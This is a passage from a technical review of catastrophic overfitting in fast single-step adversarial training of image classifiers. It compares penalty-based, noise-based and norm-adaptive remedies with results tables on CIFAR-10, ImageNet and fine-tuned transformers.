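| Mixing according to p | 50.67% | 50.57% |
| Mixing according to p, with the loss term | 56.12% | 56.12% |

Mixing in fixed proportions made training less stable, and either the loss term or the use of p prevented the collapse. The loss term again improved robustness more. Adding it to adaptive mixing gained 5.5 points, while adding adaptive mixing to the version with the loss term gained 2.6 points. The version with none of the three parts did not collapse, so this experiment cannot show that stable training requires any of them.

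PGD accuracy may also overstate the benefit. In the main CIFAR-10 comparison, FGSM-PCO was more accurate than FGSM-MEP under 50-step PGD (55.67% vs. 54.29%) but slightly less accurate under AutoAttack (48.04% vs. 48.23%).

The repeated runs on CIFAR-100, ten for each method, are better evidence of stability. FGSM-MEP collapsed in six runs and FGSM-PCO in none. If the two methods were equally prone to collapse, all six collapses would occur in FGSM-MEP runs only about 0.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues also switched to FGSM-PCO after other methods had collapsed, at epoch 16 of a CIFAR-10 run and epoch 50 of a Tiny-ImageNet run, and robustness returned in both cases.

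They acknowledge that p may be a less useful guide when there are very many classes. They trained all their networks at 8/255, so their tests at other attack strengths do not show whether training at a larger budget would be stable.

### LIET: removing label information

He and colleagues had argued that a collapsed network uses the perturbation to predict the label. In 2025, *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* extended this idea by showing that, after a collapse, some perturbations computed for one image and one class can make the network assign other images to that class. The paper suggests this helps explain why informed starts work. If the start already contains label information, the gradient computed there may add less of it.

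A plain grey image is useful for finding the signal because it has no content of its own. The paper's method, LIET, works as follows:

1. For each class c, compute s_c = ε · sign(∇L(grey image, c)).
2. For each training image of class c, either add s_c or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Take an FGSM step from the result and train on the perturbed image.

LIET stores only one pattern per class and recomputes the patterns every 10 batches on CIFAR-10 and every 20 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. It also replaces a random share of each pattern's entries with noise. The extra loss term is λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs for the clean and the attacked image. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. On CIFAR-10, λ is 100 at a budget of 8/255 and 20 at 16/255. LIET also uses a form of label smoothing that spreads the probability unevenly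 over the other classes, which is meant to remove more of the label information.

The evidence that label information transfers is much stronger at the larger budget. In collapsed CIFAR-10 networks trained at 16/255, the pattern from the grey image dominated the prediction for other images 44% of the time on average, with wide variation between the five seeds. At 8/255 the rate was 10.5%, about chance for ten classes. Those networks had also collapsed, so transferable label information cannot be a general cause of the collapse. When He and colleagues applied each perturbation to the image it came from, their test gave about 40% at 8/255, so most of the signal at this budget seems to be specific to the image.

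The 16/255 runs also show the limits of the older methods. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.11% for FGSM-PGI and 0.03% for the feature-based FGSM-UAP, although both used an informed start and a penalty. LIET reached 25.22%, but at this budget it replaces anywhere from none to all of a pattern's entries with noise of up to 2ε and stops clipping the perturbation. N-FGSM, which is based on strong noise without clipping, reached 22.50% in the same comparison with no label patterns and no penalty. The noise could therefore account for most of LIET's stability at 16/255, with the label patterns, the penalty and the label smoothing together adding less than three points.

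## Do penalties on non-linearity and inconsistent outputs prevent it?

A penalty is an extra term in the training loss that grows when the network has some unwanted property. Penalties that keep the loss nearly linear have prevented catastrophic overfitting at budgets as large as 32/255, although one of them failed in longer training at 16/255. Penalties that only compare the network's outputs for clean and attacked images work at 8/255 but often fail at larger budgets. Each penalty requires choosing a weight, λ. Training can still collapse if λ is too small, and the network learns less if λ is too large.

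### GradAlign

Since the single step fails when the loss curves, an obvious remedy is to penalise the curvature. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this in 2020 with GradAlign, which turns gradient alignment into a penalty. Training then minimises

FGSM loss + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

where η is uniform random noise within the budget. If the gradient is (0.3, −0.1) at the image and (0.3, 0.2) at the noisy point, the cosine is 0.61 and the penalty is 0.39λ. The penalty is zero when both gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths.

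It seems to matter that a penalty ignores the gradient's length. One older penalty uses the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇L(x)‖². Another, called CURE, uses the squared change in the gradient along the FGSM step. A network can reduce both by making its gradients shorter without aligning them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion added each penalty to FGSM training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10, averaged over five runs.

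| Penalty | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| Squared change in gradient (CURE) | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at 8/255. At 16/255, results with the first penalty had a standard deviation of 11 points, so some runs probably collapsed. CURE remained stable but needed a weight of 20,000 instead of 700.

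#### Why it is slow

Plain FGSM training computes an input gradient, builds the perturbation from it, and then treats the perturbation as fixed. GradAlign can't treat its gradients as fixed because its penalty depends on the cosine between them. To find how each weight affects that cosine, it has to differentiate the gradient calculation. It does this with double backpropagation, which records the operations of one backward pass and then runs a second backward pass through them.

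Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with GradAlign took about three times as long as FGSM training. Five-step PGD training requires roughly the same amount of computation. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* reports that GradAlign took only nearly twice as long as other fast methods.

#### How far it works

The next table shows when the extra time is worth spending. It gives the same group's CIFAR-10 results under PGD-50-10 after 30 epochs.

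| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD with two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| PGD with two steps and GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
| PGD with ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255, two-step PGD training takes less compute than GradAlign and produces slightly more robust models. GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where two-step PGD training is unreliable. GradAlign has no benefit when training would not have collapsed without it. On ImageNet at budgets up to 6/255, plain FGSM training stayed stable, and adding GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than one point.

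Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested GradAlign under more extreme conditions. It did not collapse at 32/255 or over 200 epochs at 8/255, but at 32/255 the network was only 23.07% accurate on clean images and 12.93% under attack.

Neither test combined a large budget with long training. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*, trained with GradAlign for 110 epochs at 16/255, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 40 and 65. One possible reason is that the penalty's weight was too small. In the original 30-epoch tests at 16/255, small weights allowed some runs to collapse, while weights from 0.25 to 4 all gave at least 26% robust accuracy. That range is wide, but the weight also has to suit the budget and the dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and 2.5 for SVHN, both at 8/255.

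GradAlign targets the curvature that makes the attack fail, so it addresses the cause more directly than most penalties do, but it does not remove whatever pushes the network towards a curved loss. It may also be stricter than necessary, since Sivashankar and Selvam found that a network can stay robust after losing much of its gradient alignment.

### ELLE: three points on a line

A function is linear if its value at any point between two others is the weighted average of their values. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, used this property to measure linearity without comparing gradients. For each image, their method, ELLE, works as follows:

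1. Draw two random points, a and b, within the budget around the image.
2. Draw a random α between 0 and 1 and compute the point between them, c = (1 − α)a + αb.
3. Add λE to the FGSM loss, where E = [ L(c) − (1 − α)L(a) − αL(b) ]².

In the one-dimensional example, the perturbation raises the loss by 4d(1 − d). If a is at d = 0, b is at d = 1 and α = 0.5, the increase is zero at both a and b. It would also be zero at the midpoint if the loss were linear, but it is actually 1, so E = 1.

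Abad Rocamora and colleagues proved that, for a smooth function, the difference inside the brackets is approximately proportional to the curvature along the line from a to b. Most of these experiments use networks made of linear pieces, so the proof does not strictly apply, but the difference still becomes large when the line crosses sharp bends between the pieces.

Because E contains only loss values, ordinary backpropagation is enough. On CIFAR-10, training took 6.29 minutes with ELLE, 5.06 with plain FGSM and 15.89 with GradAlign. The 24% increase over FGSM may be larger on other hardware. ELLE processes three extra points per image, so it needs five forward and five backward passes, while FGSM needs two of each. A GPU with spare capacity can process the extra points in parallel, but they take up more memory.

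#### Using the penalty only when needed

During the first 15 epochs, before FGSM training collapsed, ELLE kept the error E about ten times smaller than FGSM training did. The penalty was therefore restricting the network before it was needed. An adaptive version, ELLE-A, starts with λ = 0 and raises it to its maximum whenever E is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. Otherwise, λ decays gradually.

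At 8/255, ELLE-A raised AutoAttack accuracy from 42.78% to 44.32%, close to GradAlign's 44.66%. At 16/255, ELLE scored 18.28%, ELLE-A 18.03% and GradAlign 17.46%. GradAlign can probably do better than that, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 20.56% for their own networks. Abad Rocamora and colleagues could not find a weight that let GradAlign match ELLE-A at larger budgets.

#### Is it better than adding noise?

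N-FGSM, which adds strong noise to the image before the attack, is simpler than ELLE and reached 20.59% accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255 with the same short training schedule. ELLE does better when the budget is large and training is long. The table compares the two on CIFAR-10 with a wide network after 200 epochs, using 20-step PGD.

| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
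| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

ELLE did not collapse in any test on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, at perturbation sizes up to 26/255, or on SVHN, at sizes up to 12/255. ELLE-A can also be added to N-FGSM. With the wide network and a 30-epoch schedule at 26/255, this raised AutoAttack accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22%. With a smaller network, where N-FGSM had not collapsed, the gain was only about one point, and clean accuracy fell from 37.73% to 26.77%.

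ELLE's penalty could fall without the network becoming more robust, because it depends on the size of the loss. If the loss is almost zero at all the sampled points, the penalty is too, even if an attacker could find a harmful point elsewhere. Very confident outputs would produce such a loss and would also weaken the gradients that PGD uses. The AutoAttack scores make this unlikely for the networks tested, but the penalty alone doesn't rule it out.

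#### SEAT: a penalty and a shorter step

Two years before ELLE, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* derived a penalty from the gap between the actual loss and its linear approximation. Its method, SEAT, also scales the step size, because the paper attributes the collapse mainly to FGSM's fixed perturbation size. The scale is ‖δ‖₂/√n for n pixel values, which equals ε when every value moves by the full budget and is smaller otherwise. A shorter step alone can prevent the collapse at moderate budgets, so SEAT's success is weaker evidence for the penalty than GradAlign's or ELLE's. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) published a later version as *Revisiting single-step adversarial training for robustness and generalization*.

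### Penalties on changes in the output

Comparing outputs requires less computation than comparing gradients. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) introduced guided adversarial training (GAT), which uses the penalty

λ · ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²

where f is the network's output. GAT uses the squared difference twice. The single-step attack increases it along with the loss, which gives a stronger attack, and the weight update then reduces it.

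A year later, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues replaced the squared difference with a nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. Their method, NuAT, puts the output changes for a batch into one matrix, with a row for each image, and penalises its nuclear norm. Suppose there are two images and two classes. If the attack changes both outputs by (1, 0), the nuclear norm is √2, or about 1.41. If it changes one output by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), the norm is 2, although the total squared change is the same. NuAT therefore penalises varied changes more than changes that all images share.

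#### Why they fail at larger budgets

Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that these penalties push the network to be constant around each image. A constant function is also linear, so the penalties should prevent curvature if they apply everywhere within the budget. But they compare outputs only at the image and at the point the attack reaches, so a peak in the loss between the two can go unpenalized, as it can with FGSM-MEP's penalty. Once the attack fails, the penalties may even help preserve the misleading gradient by rewarding the network for keeping the two outputs alike.

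De Jorge and colleagues found that GAT and NuAT both collapsed at larger budgets on CIFAR-10. NuAT's clean accuracy shows roughly where this happened.

| Training | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT | 73.22% | 71.08% | 74.38% | 78.50% | 80.10% |
| N-FGSM with the NuAT penalty | 74.61% | 70.37% | 65.56% | 60.76% | 52.79% |

Training against larger perturbations normally lowers clean accuracy, as in the second row. But NuAT's clean accuracy rises from 12/255 onwards, because the collapsed networks were no longer learning to resist strong attacks. Combining either penalty with N-FGSM prevented the collapse and usually made the network more robust than N-FGSM alone. The penalties are therefore useful additions to a method that is already stable.

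Adding ELLE-A to GAT had a similar effect, raising its AutoAttack accuracy at 16/255 from 0.54% to 13.83%. That is still well below N-FGSM's 20.59%, so the curvature penalty did not fully make up for GAT's weaknesses.

The suitable weight for NuAT's penalty also depends on the number of classes. *SORA* notes that the usual λ = 4 works for about ten classes but makes training collapse on datasets with more, so it used λ = 1. This is likely because the same λ can restrict the network much more strongly when there are more classes. With ten classes, the nuclear norm of the matrix of output changes can be at most √10, or about 3.2, times its Frobenius norm. With 100 classes and a batch of 128, it can be up to ten times the Frobenius norm.

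### Penalising failed attacks

AAER (abnormal adversarial examples regularization), a penalty from Lin and colleagues, targets training images whose loss falls after the attack. After a collapse, the attack changes the network's outputs very differently for these abnormal examples than for normal ones. AAER therefore uses both the number of abnormal examples and how much their outputs change. The number alone would not be enough because it provides no useful gradient for training.

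Abnormal examples result from curvature, and training on them makes the curvature worse. Penalising them could break this cycle. The method compares only losses and outputs, so it does not need double backpropagation.

AAER's weakness is that an attack can fail badly without lowering the loss. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example, a step of size d raises the loss by 4d(1.1 − d). The full step (d = 1) raises it by 0.4, so the example counts as normal, even though the loss peaks at d = 0.55 with an increase of 1.21, about three times as much. The penalty would have no effect on this example until the loss became more curved, so AAER works only if some abnormal examples appear early enough.

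### Limiting jumps in the loss

Zhao and colleagues looked for warning signs in the training curves. In their 2023 experiments at 16/255, the loss on attacked images fell sharply during a collapse, while the loss on clean images changed only slightly. They therefore added a penalty on sudden changes:

w₁ · |attacked loss − last epoch's average| + w₂ · |clean loss − last epoch's average|

The penalty applies only when the clean loss differs from its average in the previous epoch by more than a limit γ. γ follows the recent rate of change in the loss and stays between 0.02 and 0.03 on CIFAR-10. If the previous epoch's average was 1.20 and the current batch has a clean loss of 1.10, the difference of 0.10 exceeds γ, so the penalty pushes the loss back up.

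The penalty may be active much of the time, although Zhao and colleagues intended it for abnormal data. If the losses of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, the average over a batch of 128 varies by about 0.09 by chance. Nearly three-quarters of batches would then exceed a limit of 0.03. The method may work partly by slowing training in general.

Zhao and colleagues added the penalty to random-start FGSM and to FGSM-MEP, which reuses perturbations from earlier epochs. The combinations are called FGSM-RS-CS and FGSM-MEP-CS, where CS stands for ConvergeSmooth. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 16/255, averaged over the best checkpoints of three runs.

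| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD | Under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 50.12% | 20.43% | 14.84% | 67 |
| FGSM-RS-CS, per batch | 65.42% | 27.85% | 19.43% | 75 |
| GradAlign | 58.17% | 24.99% | 17.02% | 135 |
| FGSM-MEP | 53.32% | 26.56% | 18.98% | 92 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS, per batch | 63.84% | 32.95% | 23.68% | 101 |
| FGSM-MEP-CS, per image | 69.84% | 32.72% | 17.74% | 104 |
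| PGD | 65.30% | 33.92% | 26.29% | 370 |

With the batch-level penalty, FGSM-MEP-CS came within three points of PGD training under AutoAttack and took less than a third of the time. Choosing the best checkpoint hides any later collapse, but Zhao and colleagues report that the final networks were only slightly less robust.

The image-level version shows how a penalty can contribute to gradient masking. It matches the batch-level version under PGD but scores six points lower under AutoAttack. Its score drops 15 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 7.6 for PGD training. Holding each image's loss near the same average may leave a loss surface on which PGD makes little progress but other attacks still succeed.

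The penalty treats a symptom, and its success depends on its settings. On CIFAR-100 at 12/255, training was stable in all three runs with w₂ = 1.0 or 1.3, but not with 0.5 or 0.7. Setting w₁ to zero gave the best results there, so limiting changes in the clean loss was enough. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, training collapsed with w₁ = 0. Zhao and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty on the distance between the current weights and the average of earlier ones. Training collapsed without this penalty. A weight of 0.1 worked, but 0.2 reduced accuracy.

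### Weaker attacks on misclassified images

The penalties so far either apply equally to every image or are triggered by a failed attack. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the images the network misclassifies contribute most to catastrophic overfitting. They divided each CIFAR-10 training batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the true class, then raised the budget for one group from 8/255 to 16/255. Training stayed stable when the high-confidence group received the larger budget, but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence group did.

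The same idea offers an explanation for lost clean accuracy. When the network misclassifies a clean image, the attack pushes the image further towards the wrong class. Training on the perturbed image strengthens misleading signals and encourages the network to use patterns in the perturbation instead of the image's content. Zhao and colleagues call this error amplification.

To test this, they divided each batch into 32 groups and halved the attack budget for the least confident group. This changed the attack on only four images per batch, yet clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Changes to training that raise one usually lower the other, so a gain in both suggests that full-strength attacks on these images were doing more harm than good. Both gains are small, however, and the first recovers only a small part of the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses.

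#### Adjusting budgets and labels

Their method, distribution-aware dynamic guidance (DDG), ranks the images in a batch of 128 and gives the image with rank r the budget

ε_r = 8/255 + (2/255) · [ tanh(r − 8) − tanh(120 − r) ]

Here r = 1 is the least confident image. Because tanh rises quickly from −1 to 1 around zero, roughly the eight least confident images get budgets near 4/255, the eight most confident get near 12/255, and the rest keep 8/255. In the published description, ranks count from the most confident image, which would reverse the intended effect.

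DDG also changes the labels of misclassified images, adding weight to the true class and subtracting some from the most likely wrong class. Finally, it penalises changes in the output between the start and end of the attack, as FGSM-PGI does. The penalty is up to 3.83 times as strong for misclassified images with small budgets as for correctly classified images with large ones.

In an ablation on CIFAR-10, the label changes and adjusted budgets raised clean accuracy, while the extra weighting and output penalty together lowered it but improved accuracy under PGD-10. The full method reached 82.67% clean accuracy, compared with 80.38% without the label changes and 81.70% without the adjusted budgets. Removing the weighting and penalty raised clean accuracy to 84.32% but lowered PGD-10 accuracy from 60.44% to 58.71%.

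#### Is the extra robustness real?

The table compares DDG with older methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using the best checkpoints. C&W is a gradient attack that lowers the true class's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong class, instead of raising the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under 50-step PGD | Under C&W | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 83.69% | 45.96% | 46.10% | 42.80% |
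| GradAlign | 80.45% | 47.63% | 46.94% | 43.92% |
| GAT | 81.53% | 52.95% | 49.76% | 47.68% |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.71% | 54.38% | 50.88% | 48.60% |
| DDG | 82.67% | 59.33% | 49.86% | 48.08% |

DDG scores five points higher than FGSM-PGI under PGD but half a point lower under AutoAttack. Zhao and colleagues explain that PGD moves an image towards any wrong class, while C&W targets the easiest one, so sharper boundaries between classes could help against PGD alone. Gradient masking is another explanation. DDG's changes to the labels and outputs may make the gradient of the cross-entropy loss less useful to an attacker, a problem C&W avoids by using a different loss. Either way, PGD overstates DDG's advantage. DDG still has about one point more clean accuracy than FGSM-PGI at similar robustness.

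The comparison provides little evidence about preventing collapse, because even FGSM-RS remained stable in it. The evidence that weaker attacks on low-confidence images reduce the risk comes mainly from the four-group experiment. Training DDG with a base budget of 16/255, where FGSM-RS normally collapses, would be a harder test.

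## In which settings does it occur?

Catastrophic overfitting occurs in one-step training of ResNets on CIFAR-10, but also with two-step attacks, on ImageNet, in vision transformers and under budgets that limit how many pixels an attack can change. Larger budgets generally make it more likely. The budget at which it begins depends on the dataset, the network and the initial weights.

### "Free" and few-step training

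In 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that catastrophic overfitting can occur in two-step PGD training and in "free" training, which updates the weights between attack steps. The table shows the final accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD-50-10, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 45.10% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
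| "Free" | 45.90% | 0.00% | 43.16% | 18.50% |
| PGD with two steps | 48.43% | 9.92% | 47.28% | 14.30% |
| PGD with ten steps | 50.04% | 33.24% | 52.08% | 38.32% |

On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, every "free" run lost all its robustness. The two-step runs averaged 9.92% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some collapsed and others did not. The spread on SVHN at 12/255 is similar.

The 18.50% for "free" training on SVHN reflects a different failure. All five networks assigned every image to the same class, which is correct for 18.5% of the test images with or without an attack.

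Step size matters as well as the number of steps. In He and colleagues' experiments, even multi-step PGD training collapsed when the steps were large. "Free" training takes steps of the full size ε, which may be why it fails at 16/255.

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, two attack steps are often enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with one, two, four and eight steps. Only one-step training collapsed, after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10. In every three epochs, their method uses one for clean images blended in pairs, one for single-step examples and one for multi-step examples. With two-step PGD in the third epoch, the method requires the same average computation as FGSM training, and Wang and colleagues report that it avoids collapse.

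Training with two steps does not always prevent catastrophic overfitting at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that an earlier group saw two-step training collapse. They suggest that their own learning-rate schedule helped prevent this by acting as a form of early stopping. At larger budgets, they compared two steps with ten, as did de Jorge and colleagues, so the smallest sufficient number of steps remains unknown.

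### ImageNet and other datasets

ImageNet results conflict on whether a random start helps. The table compares runs from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) and de Jorge and colleagues (2022). Both groups trained with plain FGSM and FGSM-RS and tested with PGD-50-10.

| Budget | Plain FGSM, 2020 | FGSM-RS, 2020 | Plain FGSM, 2022 | FGSM-RS, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 38.2% | 36.9% |
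| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 16.5% |

No network collapsed at perturbation budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start network collapsed in the 2020 experiments, and the plain FGSM network collapsed in the 2022 experiments. The 2020 collapse came very early in training, after about three epochs, and gradient alignment fell at the same time. In the stable runs at smaller budgets, alignment declined gradually, as it does in PGD training.

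Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with other random seeds because of the computation required. Their result at 6/255 is therefore weak evidence that random starts do harm on ImageNet. Both methods may be close to failing at this budget, so chance or small differences in the training set-up could decide which one fails. Jia and colleagues' FGSM-RS run at 8/255 also collapsed, which shows that collapse can occur on ImageNet without the artificial patterns that induced it on ImageNet-100.

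Catastrophic overfitting may occur on other datasets at a perturbation budget that is safe on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, FGSM-RS lost all its robustness on SVHN, and even N-FGSM failed on the medical images of PathMNIST.

### Limiting the length instead of the largest change

An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) compared ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets in one-step training of a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Training collapsed with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not with an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. Their NeurIPS 2025 abstract, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, describes the collapse as mainly an ℓ∞ problem when perturbations are small.

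The two budgets differed greatly in size, however. A full FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. The ℓ2 budget allowed only 0.125, about a fourteenth of that. Shorter perturbations make collapse less likely under any norm, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the choice of norm. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also induced collapse under an ℓ2 limit of 1.5 by adding patterns to the images.

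### Adapting the norm to the gradient

Mehouachi and Jabari use the ℓp norm to move gradually between the two kinds of budget:

‖δ‖p = ( |δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Setting p = 2 gives the Euclidean length, and the norm approaches the largest absolute entry as p grows. Their attack, lp-FGSM, computes each entry of the perturbation from the gradient g:

δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · ( |gᵢ| / ‖g‖q )^(q − 1), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

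For the gradient (0.3, −0.1), p = 2 gives (0.95ε, −0.32ε) and p = 4 gives (0.95ε, −0.66ε). As p goes to infinity, q approaches 1 and the perturbation approaches that of FGSM, (ε, −ε). Lowering p mainly reduces the change to pixel values with small gradient entries. ZeroGrad also reduces the change to these values, but with a sharp cutoff.

No fixed p worked well everywhere. With p at 2 or 4, training was stable, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20–40%. On CIFAR-10, p could be raised to about 16 to 32 before training collapsed, but on CIFAR-100 training already failed at 16.

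The adaptive version therefore chooses p separately for each image, according to how concentrated the gradient is. It measures this with a participation ratio, adapted from quantum mechanics:

PR₁ = ( ‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂ )²

PR₁ equals n if all n entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. For (0.3, −0.1) it is 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6, out of a maximum of 2. The ratio also gives the angle θ between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation, since cos θ = √(PR₁ / n). The angle is large when the gradient is concentrated in a few entries, because FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the loss.

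The method lowers p until the angle has shrunk by approximately a chosen fraction β:

q = 1 + [ cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1 ] / ΔH

The entropy gap ΔH is the average of ln|gᵢ| weighted by |gᵢ|, minus the unweighted average. In the two-pixel example, θ is 26.6° and ΔH is 0.27. With β = 0.1, these values give q = 1.08 and p ≈ 13, so the perturbation is (0.98ε, −0.90ε).

#### How well it works

The table compares lp-FGSM with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 30 epochs of training.

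| Budget | N-FGSM, PGD-50-10 | lp-FGSM, PGD-50-10 | N-FGSM, AutoAttack | lp-FGSM, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 49.51% | 51.31% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 36.82% | 41.09% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 25.11% | 37.16% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the lead is 12 points under PGD but only 3.4 under AutoAttack, so PGD greatly overstates the advantage. The published results are also inconsistent at 8/255, where FGSM-RS scores 0.00% under PGD but 35.77% under AutoAttack. The same networks could hardly produce both figures, because AutoAttack is normally the stronger test.

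Mehouachi and Jabari also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD at 6/255, compared with the 17.12% de Jorge and colleagues published for N-FGSM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, lp-FGSM did not collapse in 200 epochs at 8/255 or 16/255, although robust overfitting gradually developed.

Later runs with a ResNet-18 used the code and settings of Pan and Yao's benchmark. Replacing the FGSM step with the adaptive one raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.28% to 46.77% and increased training time by 2%. On CIFAR-100, the same β of 0.04 led to a late collapse. Checkpoint selection kept an earlier network, which scored 24.27%. Mehouachi and Jabari recommend a larger β for this dataset.

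Adding a noisy start and a penalty on output changes raised the scores to 49.62% on CIFAR-10 and 26.40% on CIFAR-100, with no collapse in three runs on either dataset. With the same additions but the FGSM step, one of three CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. This suggests that the adaptive step is safer, but one collapse in three runs is too little evidence to show it.

#### Is concentration the cause?

The participation ratio fell sharply when FGSM training collapsed, but this is only a correlation. The success of lp-FGSM is not decisive either, because lowering p also shortens the perturbation. For example, if the entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient follow a bell curve, the formula gives a p of about 37 with β = 0.04. At a budget of 8/255, the typical change per pixel value is then at most 6.4/255, less than the 7/255 that let plain FGSM match FGSM-RS in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiment. A comparison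 with FGSM steps of the same average length would help to separate the effect of p from the effect of perturbation length.

### Changing only a few pixels

An ℓ0 budget limits how many pixels an attack can change, but not by how much. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, found that one-step training collapses under this budget too. They attribute the collapse to the attack's poor choice of pixels. A one-step attack must choose all its pixels from a single gradient, while a multi-step attack can revise its choice.

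They also found that the loss is more rugged in ℓ0 training than in ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 training, and that this ruggedness can make the collapse worse. Their remedy, Fast-LS-ℓ0, smooths the loss with soft labels and a loss function that balances clean accuracy against robustness. It prevented the collapse and narrowed the gap to multi-step training. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of shared features, but the method also changes the loss function, so the soft labels may explain only part of the improvement.

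The evidence for ℓ1 budgets, which limit the total size of the changes, is only indirect. The loss is smoother than under ℓ0, which should make one-step training easier but does not show that it is stable.

### Fine-tuning a robust network

Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, found that plain FGSM is much more stable when fine-tuning an existing network on a new dataset than when training one from scratch. They fine-tuned two transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, on Caltech256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers102, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Both models had already undergone adversarial training on ImageNet at 4/255.

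None of the FGSM runs collapsed at 4/255 or 8/255. The table shows the results at larger perturbation budgets for Swin-B on Caltech256, a dataset of images of everyday objects in 256 categories.

| Weights that fine-tuning changes | Largest stable budget tested | Budget at which collapse began |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 8/255 | 12/255 |
| Small added layers and the classifier (Adapter) | 12/255 | 16/255 |
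| Bias terms and the classifier (BitFit) | 16/255 | 24/255 |
| The final classifier only (linear probing) | 32/255 | None |

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that changing fewer weights prevents the collapse by limiting how much the network's features can change. This fits the evidence that sensitivity to noise develops in the early layers, which linear probing leaves untouched. However, preventing the collapse does not make the attack used in training stronger. At 32/255, the FGSM-tuned classifier had 5.0% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 10.9% for the PGD-tuned one.

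At the usual perturbation budgets, FGSM training gave only slightly less robustness than seven-step PGD training. Averaged over the five datasets and four ways of fine-tuning Swin-B, its robust accuracy was 0.39 points lower at 4/255 and 1.39 points lower at 8/255, while its clean accuracy was slightly higher. In AutoAttack tests on the Dogs and Flowers datasets, the average gap in robust accuracy was half a point or less.

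FGSM training took about a quarter as long as PGD training. On one A100 GPU, fine-tuning all of Swin-B's weights on Caltech256 took 3.9 hours with FGSM and 13.5 hours with PGD. Adding GradAlign increased the average FGSM training time by 51% without improving average robustness.

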